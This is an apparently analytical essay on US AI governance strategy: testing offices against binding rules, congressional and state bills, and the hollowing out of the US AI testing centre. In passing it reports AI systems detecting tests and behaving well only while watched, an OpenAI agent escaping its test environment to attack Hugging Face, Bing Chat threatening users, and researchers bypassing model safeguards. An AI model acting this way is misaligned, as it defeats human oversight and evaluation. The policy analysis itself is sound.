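Even this voluntary scheme nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of an earlier version about three hours before the ceremony. His former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned that morning to pass on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, even though the draft already ruled that out. The White House finished the framework on August 3 but did not publish it or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October it was still unclear to outsiders which models the framework covered.

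Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took two frontier models off the market, as Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on June 30. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the episode had turned the testing framework into de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only.

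The best reply to the argument from authority is that a government without an AI statute can sometimes do much more than warn, because it can use powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. A developer that knows this has a reason to cooperate with a testing office. But those powers may fit AI badly. Rasser notes that the export-control law dates from 2018, and that it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on American servers has received an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. The restriction was also crude, since a rule about foreigners ended up cutting off Americans.

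The government's problem in June was also one of judgement. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. Rasser could not establish whether anyone independent had checked it before the Commerce Department acted. The US centre did help later, when its researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The episode therefore supports both sides, because the government had the power to stop a model but no trusted way to decide whether it should.

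Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with new legal powers to impose proportionate emergency remedies. A power to order a delay is close to a substantive rule applied case by case, so this proposal goes well beyond building government capacity. Anthropic also called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without considered regulation now, panicked regulation would follow. The Commerce Department sent its letter seventeen days after they published.

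### What smaller campaigns cost

Some advocates want an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. They consider testing offices and disclosure laws weak measures. Neither is likely to prevent a catastrophe by itself, and lobbying for either takes time that could go to the ban. Even signing a letter in support of transparency reports may confuse some of a group's supporters if the group called for a worldwide halt a month earlier.

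Weak laws might also reduce the demand for strong ones. A legislator who has just voted for a testing office can tell the next advocates who visit that the state has already dealt with AI. Advocates call this regulation fatigue. But a small law might instead get legislators used to regulating AI and make the next law easier to pass.

Advocates who prefer strong rules admit that the evidence on whether weak regulations lead to strong ones is mixed. Weak regulations have sometimes come before strong ones and sometimes led nowhere. Even where strong rules followed, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. Psychologists have studied a related question, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Advocates could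 have learned little even from a clear result, because an individual answering an experimenter's request is a poor model of a legislature under pressure from lobbyists.

The best reply is that strong rules need some capacity first. A government can't enforce a ban on superintelligence unless it knows who could build it, which means monitoring developers or their hardware. A standards body could settle in advance who would oversee the companies and could work out which rules would help. Incident reports and whistleblower protections could expose a "warning shot", an alarming but limited failure that persuades governments to act.

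Advocates of a ban doubt that testing offices will provide this warning reliably. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A system capable enough to threaten human survival might also be capable enough to behave well until the test was over, and the office would then reassure the government when it most needed a warning. This is a serious problem for any plan in which the legislature waits for the office's findings before acting, and just as serious for a mandatory testing rule, which would rely on the same tests. Security standards and bans depend less on those tests.

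Opportunity cost is a reason to prefer strong measures to weak ones, not rules to capacity. A weak binding law could cause as much fatigue as a testing office, possibly more, because it looks more like a finished job. Salib's reasoning also applies to advocates of a ban. If no legislature is offering one, rejecting a useful smaller law may leave them with nothing.

### When does learning become delay?

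Casper and colleagues point out that opponents of regulation have often asked for more evidence. They print three such statements side by side with the subject removed, and ask readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without a thorough understanding. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because evidence was lacking for the "hypothetical risks" it addressed.

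The exercise shows how easily the same language can serve different purposes, but not that the members of Congress were wrong. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence about catastrophic AI risk in 2024 was much thinner. The dangers of tobacco and climate change also proved real, and a fair test would include false alarms.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court. Some failures also give little warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded during a launch. A government that waits for evidence before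 it sets binding rules may find that nobody has a reason to produce that evidence.

Research can also be biased. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The call could still be right, but legislators reading it would have wanted to know about those ties.

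Casper and colleagues make recommendations that support the capacity side nearly as much as the rules side. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which they say includes both reporting duties and government AI institutes. Winter and Bullock want much the same measures first.

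The two positions differ more over imperfect definitions. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, because these may be the only workable guide until agencies can evaluate models well. A company wrongly included in a registration scheme has to fill in some extra paperwork, but a company wrongly included in a ban on certain releases is harmed far more. A badly fitting threshold is therefore a stronger objection to a substantive rule than to a disclosure duty.

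Supporters of building government capacity first can fairly reply that setting up an office and requiring reports is not the same as waiting. That reply fails if the government funds the office but lets developers decide what information it gets. It is also weaker if nobody has said in advance which findings would justify a rule, because opponents can then keep asking for another study.

### A worked comparison

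Each strategy needs several steps to succeed, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows which steps matter most. An effective rule that comes in time is worth 100 points, and each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Rules first | Capacity first |
|---|---|---|
| The first law passes | 10% | 50% |
| The rule lasts, or the office survives | 70% | 50% |
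| A later rule passes | Not needed | 30% |
| The rule comes in time | Assumed | 60% |
| The rule fits the risk | 50% | 80% |
| Expected value | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |

The expected value is 100 multiplied by every percentage in the column. For rules first it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5. For capacity first it is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 3.6. In this example the office is five times as likely to pass as the rule, and the later rule is much more likely to fit, but the extra steps cancel almost all of these advantages.

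Small changes in the assumptions determine which approach scores higher. If the office's chance of survival falls from 50% to 25%, building capacity first is worth 1.8 points. Halving the chance that the later rule comes in time has the same effect. Doubling the chance of passing an early rule, from 10% to 20%, would make putting rules first worth 7 points.

The calculation assumes that an early rule always comes in time, which favours rules first. If very short timelines halved the chance of being in time under both strategies, rules first would be worth 1.75 points and capacity first 1.8, another near tie. Short timelines favour rules first only if they reduce that chance more for capacity first, the slower route.

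The calculation also leaves out the office's direct benefits. Even if no rule followed, a testing office might help developers fix a dangerous model or help the government avoid a mistake like a needless shutdown. If a surviving office were worth 5 points by itself, its 25% chance of passing and surviving would add 1.25 points, bringing the total for putting capacity first to 4.85.

The comparison also omits the chance that the later rule might have passed without the office, and including it weakens the case for capacity. Suppose that without an office a later rule would have a 20% chance of passing, a 60% chance of coming in time and a 50% chance of fitting, making it worth 6 points on average. With a surviving office the later rule is worth 14.4 points, so the office adds 8.4, and a one-in-four chance of getting such an office is worth 2.1. The value of rules first also falls, because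 an early rule worth 35 points once passed adds only 29 to the 6 expected without it, and a 10% chance of that gain is worth 2.9. This assumes that passing the early rule would prevent a later one.

Real events would also change several of the percentages at once. A frightening AI incident could make an early rule easier to pass, protect an office's budget and lead Congress to act on the office's advice. And the comparison treats the two campaigns as needing equal resources. If a group could run three capacity campaigns in different places with the political capital that one rules campaign takes, the near tie would become a clear lead for capacity.

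## Is capacity cheaper to win?

We can use legislative records to test the worked comparison's guess that a new office is five times as likely to pass as an early rule. Passing a law takes votes, public money and whatever opponents demand in exchange. In Congress, bills for a testing office have won committee votes very easily, but funding has been hard to secure. The draft bill that offered the most money would also have displaced state laws.

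### Easy votes in committee

Obernolte's bill to write the US centre into law, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 a week after he introduced it in June 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks. According to its record, the House Science Committee approved all ten AI bills it considered that morning, eight of them unanimously and two with a single vote against. All ten dealt with research, education, measurement or voluntary standards, which are the committee's usual business. A bill that puts duties on AI companies goes mainly to another committee, Energy and Commerce, where it is likely to meet more resistance. A friendly committee is an advantage of asking for an office, but it helps only until the bill leaves that committee.

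The same committee had approved a similar bill, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, on September 11, 2024. It would have given the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved its own version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that July. Neither chamber held a floor vote on either bill, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

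Timing explains part of this. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* noted that Congress was about to adjourn until after the November election. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that Obernolte promised to fight for floor time late in the year for a related bill on reporting AI incidents. Then Donald Trump, who had promised to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, won the presidency. Republican leaders probably saw little reason to use scarce floor time to make a Biden-era office permanent just before a new administration could decide what to do with it, and the bill could die without any member voting against it.

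The 2026 bill could go the same way. As of early August, Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no scheduled floor vote, and AIP lists the June committee vote as the bill's latest action. Other members have written similar bills. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act returned in a 2026 version, which MeriTalk reports would also expand federal authority to hire AI experts. Another House bill opens with a section on the centre, as Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* shows. Many legislators like the idea, but few treat it as a priority, and bills usually don't reach the floor unless somebody does.

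*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) observes that state AI laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers, and the Illinois law requires independent audits. Over roughly the same period, Congress failed to write one small office into law. The state laws mostly impose disclosure duties, so they are poor evidence that substantive rules are easy to win. But they suggest that an advocate's choice of legislature can matter more than the choice between an office and a duty.

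The easiest way to create an office is without the legislature. The Commerce Department set up the centre in 2023, and Congress later funded it without passing a statute to establish it. A later administration can reverse such a decision just as easily.

### Why AI companies support a testing office

In 2024, several of the companies whose models the centre would test asked Congress to make it permanent. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Scale AI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, also endorsed the bill. That October, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits signed a letter urging Congress to act before the end of the year.

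OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047 that same summer. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should handle AI's national security risks. Supporting a federal testing office made this argument easier to defend, because a company could point to the office as the better alternative. Anthropic instead asked for large changes to SB 1047, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

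The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as it stood shortly before the committee amended it, suggests why companies find a testing office easy to support. Companies would enter testing agreements voluntarily. The centre's director would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce anything, and would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standards or guidelines. The centre could choose whether to publish its evaluations.

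Companies would also benefit, because the centre could run classified tests on their behalf. A developer usually cannot test whether its model reveals classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, because its staff are not allowed to see that knowledge. The centre would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, which would help companies that want Washington to treat them as a national asset.

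One clause in the bill matters a great deal for the strategy of building capacity first. It requires that whatever a company shares with the centre stay confidential unless the company consents to its release, and it bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. For example, if a developer shared internal test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, California could not use those results to restrict the model. It is unclear whether the clause also covers what the centre itself discovers through the access the company gave it.

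Such a clause is sensible because companies that feared punishment would share less. But the argument for building capacity first assumes that a government will learn from its testing office and then write better rules. This bill would keep some of the best information from the regulators who would need it. The centre is easy to vote for partly because its supporters have already given up the connection between testing and regulation.

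Industry support also has a limit. Industry groups opposed a June 2026 draft bill that would have made the centre more like a regulator, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), even though the bill would also have blocked many state laws.

### The money is harder to get

Nobody on the committee voted against H.R. 9363, but the centre's funding stayed at $20 million a year even though both the bill's sponsor and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be even higher than those in the proposed amendments, including Obernolte's for $100 million.

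Babin did not say who would object to a larger sum. The House usually passes uncontroversial bills by a shortcut that requires a two-thirds majority, and a fivefold increase in cost might give opponents of federal spending a reason to vote against the bill. By Babin's figures, venture capitalists invested about $194 billion in 2025 in American AI companies, the industry the centre would test. That is nearly ten thousand times what the bill would authorize for the centre each year.

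The cap on technical experts is also tight. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 specialists outside the ordinary civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, though it could hire other staff on ordinary terms. The centre would have to test American and foreign models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It would also have to work on defences against seven kinds of attack on AI systems, and decide within 180 days which systems counted as "frontier".

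The committee then gave the centre more work but no more money or experts. It adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their outputs, and on tracking AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Members could add duties by voice vote at no immediate cost, but to add money they had to agree on an amount with colleagues outside the committee.

The centre's legal basis would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, that legal basis would expire about three months into the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

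Binding duties have an advantage over government capacity here, because companies pay most of the cost of complying with them. In California's SB 53, the duties on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, but the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, could start only if the legislature separately appropriated money.

The worked comparison did not account for the chance that a new office would start without enough money. If the office had a 40% chance of adequate funding and would achieve nothing without it, capacity first would be worth about 1.4 points instead of 3.6, compared with 3.5 for rules first. This adjustment is too harsh, because a small office can do some useful testing and a rule also loses value when nobody has the money to enforce it. Still, an advocate who counts only the chance of passing a bill will overestimate how easy it is to win capacity.

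### What the Great American AI Act offered, and what it cost

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much larger framework than the separate bill for the centre that Obernolte introduced two weeks later. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Four other members, two from each party, joined the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

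The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the centre for fiscal 2027 through 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same draft would have put duties on developers and restricted state laws.

| | H.R. 9363 as drafted | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million a year for six years | $100 million a year for three years |
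| The centre's home | Inside NIST | Outside NIST |
| Power over companies | None | Rules on audits, with penalties |
| Duties on developers | None | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, undergo audits |
| State laws | No general preemption | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development |

The duties resembled those in California and New York. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company would have to publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

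Private auditors licensed by the centre would check whether developers followed these requirements and whether their precautions were adequate. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comes close to a substantive safety standard, but Bullock points out that the consequences for a company whose precautions fall short are unclear in the draft. A developer might be fined for refusing to hire an auditor but face no penalty for ignoring an auditor's advice.

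Bullock thinks the power to make rules would have been very valuable. His example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had the capacity to set a minimum quality for these documents, which would have made the disclosure duty stronger.

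In exchange, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. How much it blocked would have depended on how courts read that phrase. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. Bullock expects courts to read the phrase more broadly, so that it also covers laws in Texas and Colorado. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He would have considered the draft a very reasonable compromise if it had replaced only the three frontier safety laws. He judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good, although he is a strong advocate of building federal capacity.

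Obernolte went on to introduce the office by itself, without preempting state laws, so preemption was not a condition of the office alone. He had backed the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which Bullock says would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing, and had then spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He wanted preemption and offered the larger office and the new duties to get it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the text on the centre drew on the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which already had support from both parties. A popular office is useful to anyone assembling such a deal, and advocates who call an office their first priority should expect people to offer them one in return for accepting preemption of state laws.

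Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats objected to the draft's preemption of state laws and Republicans objected to regulation. Several AI safety groups also opposed the draft because of its limits on state laws.

On July 23 the same six members introduced the part on developers' duties as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with requirements that vary by developer size. One sponsor says coverage now depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. The bill would set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which sounds closer to the narrow exchange that Bullock favoured. The announcement does not mention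 the centre or its budget.

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill had become more urgent in July, when an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment attacked Hugging Face. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Camden's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group pressed House leaders to act that month.

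A frightening incident can make binding rules, as well as government offices, politically easier to win. Subramanyam first responded to the Hugging Face breach by asking for stronger requirements on developers. In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) called the Republicans' participation notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

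Congress is now considering the office and the duties in separate bills. A committee unanimously approved the bill for the office, which provides little money and no power over companies. The FRONTIER Act, which would impose the duties on developers, had not reached a committee vote by early September. This is consistent with offices being easier to pass, although the FRONTIER Act is also newer and faces a harder committee.

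### Two state bargains

In California and New York, bills combined an office with binding rules, so negotiators could give up one to save the other.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have set safety requirements for developers, including the ability to shut a model down. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would receive developers' annual certifications, issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs.

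In August 2024 the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, removed the division. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, housed in an existing agency, would have taken over some of its work, such as approving safety guidance and rules for auditors. California was closing a large budget deficit that year, which probably made a new office harder to justify. But Anthropic had asked for the division's removal in July because it wanted the state to have much less power to act before a model had caused harm, and it argued that the division would then be unnecessary.

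The amendments weakened the rules as well. The attorney general could no longer sue over unsafe practices unless they had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

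The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, did not create an office. Its strongest clause barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreement dropped the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's SB 53. It also added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. Bullock says the transparency provisions of the New York and California laws are substantially identical, but notes that New York's department has some power to make rules, which could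 in theory strengthen the state's provisions.

New York fits the claim that capacity is easier to win than binding rules. The governor would not accept a ban on unsafe releases but would accept an office. California is a counterexample, because legislators removed the office from the bill but kept weaker versions of the substantive rules.

California's division would have helped administer safety requirements, so companies that disliked the requirements had good reason to dislike the division too. New York's office, by contrast, mainly oversees disclosure. It also sits inside a department that already supervised banks and insurers, whereas California would have had to build its division from nothing. An office that enforces a strict rule is likely to face much the same opponents as the rule. The US centre avoids most of them because it has no rule to enforce.

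Both legislatures also passed substantive rules, but the governors stopped them. Legislative votes were therefore a smaller obstacle than the claim that capacity is easier to win would suggest, at least in states where one party controls the legislature. Two well-known bills cannot establish how often this happens, but they give advocates a reason to ask what a governor or president will sign before spending a session persuading legislators who may already agree.

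Illinois is an example of what a legislature can get without funding an office. Its law requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. The developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and thinks their main reason to be strict will be the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit.

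## How can an AI office be hollowed out?

A government that dislikes an AI office can weaken it without closing it. It can leave the top job vacant, let specialists go, give the work to another agency or forbid the office to publish. Congress doesn't have to vote on any of this. The worked comparison's 50% chance that a new office survives doesn't account for this, because it assumes that an office either lasts or disappears.

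### Why courts seldom intervene

*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021), a *Harvard Law Review* article, distinguishes "substantive" deregulation, which repeals particular rules, from "structural" deregulation, which wears down an agency's ability to do the work Congress gave it. The structural methods include understaffing the agency, leaving its top posts vacant, ignoring its experts, moving its resources elsewhere, loading it with busywork and damaging its reputation. Freeman and Jacobs consider the first Trump administration perhaps the most extreme recent case. They also name Nixon and Reagan, and expect presidents of either party to use the same methods.

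Repealing a rule is generally easier to challenge in court than leaving an office understaffed, because repeal is a formal act. The agency must follow the rulemaking procedure and issue a final decision, and a company or citizen harmed by that decision can then sue. Most such suits rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review only final agency action, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains. If three specialists resign and nobody replaces them, there may be no final action to challenge. It would also be hard to find a plaintiff who could prove that the vacancies had injured them personally.

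The same act allows suits over an agency's failure to act, but the Supreme Court limited those suits in 2004. Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress wanted to keep suitable for wilderness status. The court held that judges can force an agency to act only when the law requires a discrete, specific action, and that a general duty to protect the land was too broad. By that reasoning, a statutory duty to "evaluate frontier models" would be hard to enforce against an AI office that evaluated one model a year. A duty to deliver a named report by a fixed date would be easier to enforce.

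Courts are also reluctant to supervise how an agency divides its money. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court declined to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the programme but had never funded it separately. The service had paid for it out of a lump-sum appropriation, and the court left the division of that sum to the agency.

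Congress exempted agency management and personnel from the notice-and-comment procedure, and courts generally hold that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Other statutes protect civil servants, limit temporary appointments and restrict a president's power to withhold money. Freeman and Jacobs find that presidents can work around all of these statutes. They conclude that only Congress can stop a president determined to incapacitate an agency, and they expect that to be politically difficult.

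A much larger test came four years after Freeman and Jacobs published their article. In March 2025, the Education Department announced that it would lay off nearly 1,400 people as part of a plan to halve its workforce. A federal judge blocked the layoffs because he thought they would leave the department unable to perform its legal duties. In July, the Supreme Court let them go ahead while the lawsuit continued, and gave no reasons. The judge was more willing to intervene than Freeman and Jacobs might have predicted, but the department could still dismiss its staff before any court had made a final decision on whether the layoffs were lawful.

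The US centre has even less legal protection than the agencies Freeman and Jacobs discuss. Their article is about presidents who prevent agencies from carrying out a statute. The centre has no statute of its own, so a president who weakens it is mostly changing the executive branch's own arrangements.

### The centre's changing name and role

The Commerce Department announced the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. A consortium of more than 280 organisations, by NIST's count, formed around it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. When President Trump took office in January 2025, the institute was a little over a year old and closely associated with his predecessor.

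Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and complained that the government had used national security as a pretext for regulation. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The next name change, in autumn 2026, seems to have been mostly a matter of vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and within two weeks news reports were using the centre's current name.

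The 2025 renaming is weaker evidence of hollowing out than it looks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre went on testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's instructions. These agreements cover tests before and after a model's release.

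An executive order in June 2026 probably did more to reduce the centre's role. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department got only a consultative role. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

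There is a good argument for giving the NSA this work, since it has far more experience of offensive hacking than a small standards office and its staff can handle classified information. CISA was a stranger choice, because the administration had already cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a left-leaning law and policy institute. CISA had also lacked a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

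### Staff and leadership

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. ABC News mentions other departures but gives no number, and there is little evidence that the centre has lost its expertise. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people in Washington still considered its technical staff among the strongest in the federal government. The staff included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, and in an office as small as the American one, a few resignations could end a line of research.

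The centre's budget grew modestly during the months when it was losing its director and its right to publish, so an advocate who watched only the budget would have missed those losses. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, the country's main AI testing office. Burns was out within days, though accounts differ on why. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked someone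 else.

The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in his own post for only three weeks, took over as acting head. In July the department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but ABC News found the post still vacant in November.

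An acting head can keep tests running, but Raman also has to manage the rest of NIST. A temporary leader has less standing to argue with a cabinet secretary or to promise a new recruit that the office's priorities will last. What happened to Burns may also discourage candidates for the permanent job.

### The halt to public reports

In early June 2026 White House officials told the centre to pause its public reports on the models it tested. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the June executive order, and the officials expected the centre to keep testing models and sharing the results within government. Five months later the reports had not resumed. In May the Commerce Department had also removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft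 without explaining why, according to Transformer.

Officials had a plausible reason to withhold some results. They worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed account of a model's abilities could show an attacker what to try. That risk would justify leaving out details or delaying a report until developers had fixed the problem. The case for withholding every report, including those on models whose weights anyone can already download, seems weaker.

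The halt drew criticism from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, and that published findings helped researchers outside government. He noted that under the June order the director of the NSA would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Even an office with supporters in Congress can evidently lose a power that Congress has never written into law.

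The halt also weakens the case for building capacity first, because legislators can't learn from reports they never see. If the centre reports only to the executive, legislators have to rely on leaks, briefings or the companies. It is also unclear whether they will see the results of the voluntary hacking tests that the administration settled in August. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, a White House official would not immediately say how the government would report the results.

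Outsiders now learn more from UK AISI than from the US centre. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that the US centre found. The US centre may have found some and kept them confidential, but outsiders cannot check. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and use it to write national standards.

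### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

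Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass an AI company or the president. The arrangement is also informal, which makes it hard for Congress or a journalist to find out who approved a decision.

Other people think closeness could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because the centre was getting little attention where it was. It had apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the government took them off the market in June, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what they could do. Yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to the president. No one in the federal government or at an AI company has a legal duty to listen to the centre, but a well-placed official might at least get decision-makers to read the test results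 before they act. The British institute has such links through its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI.

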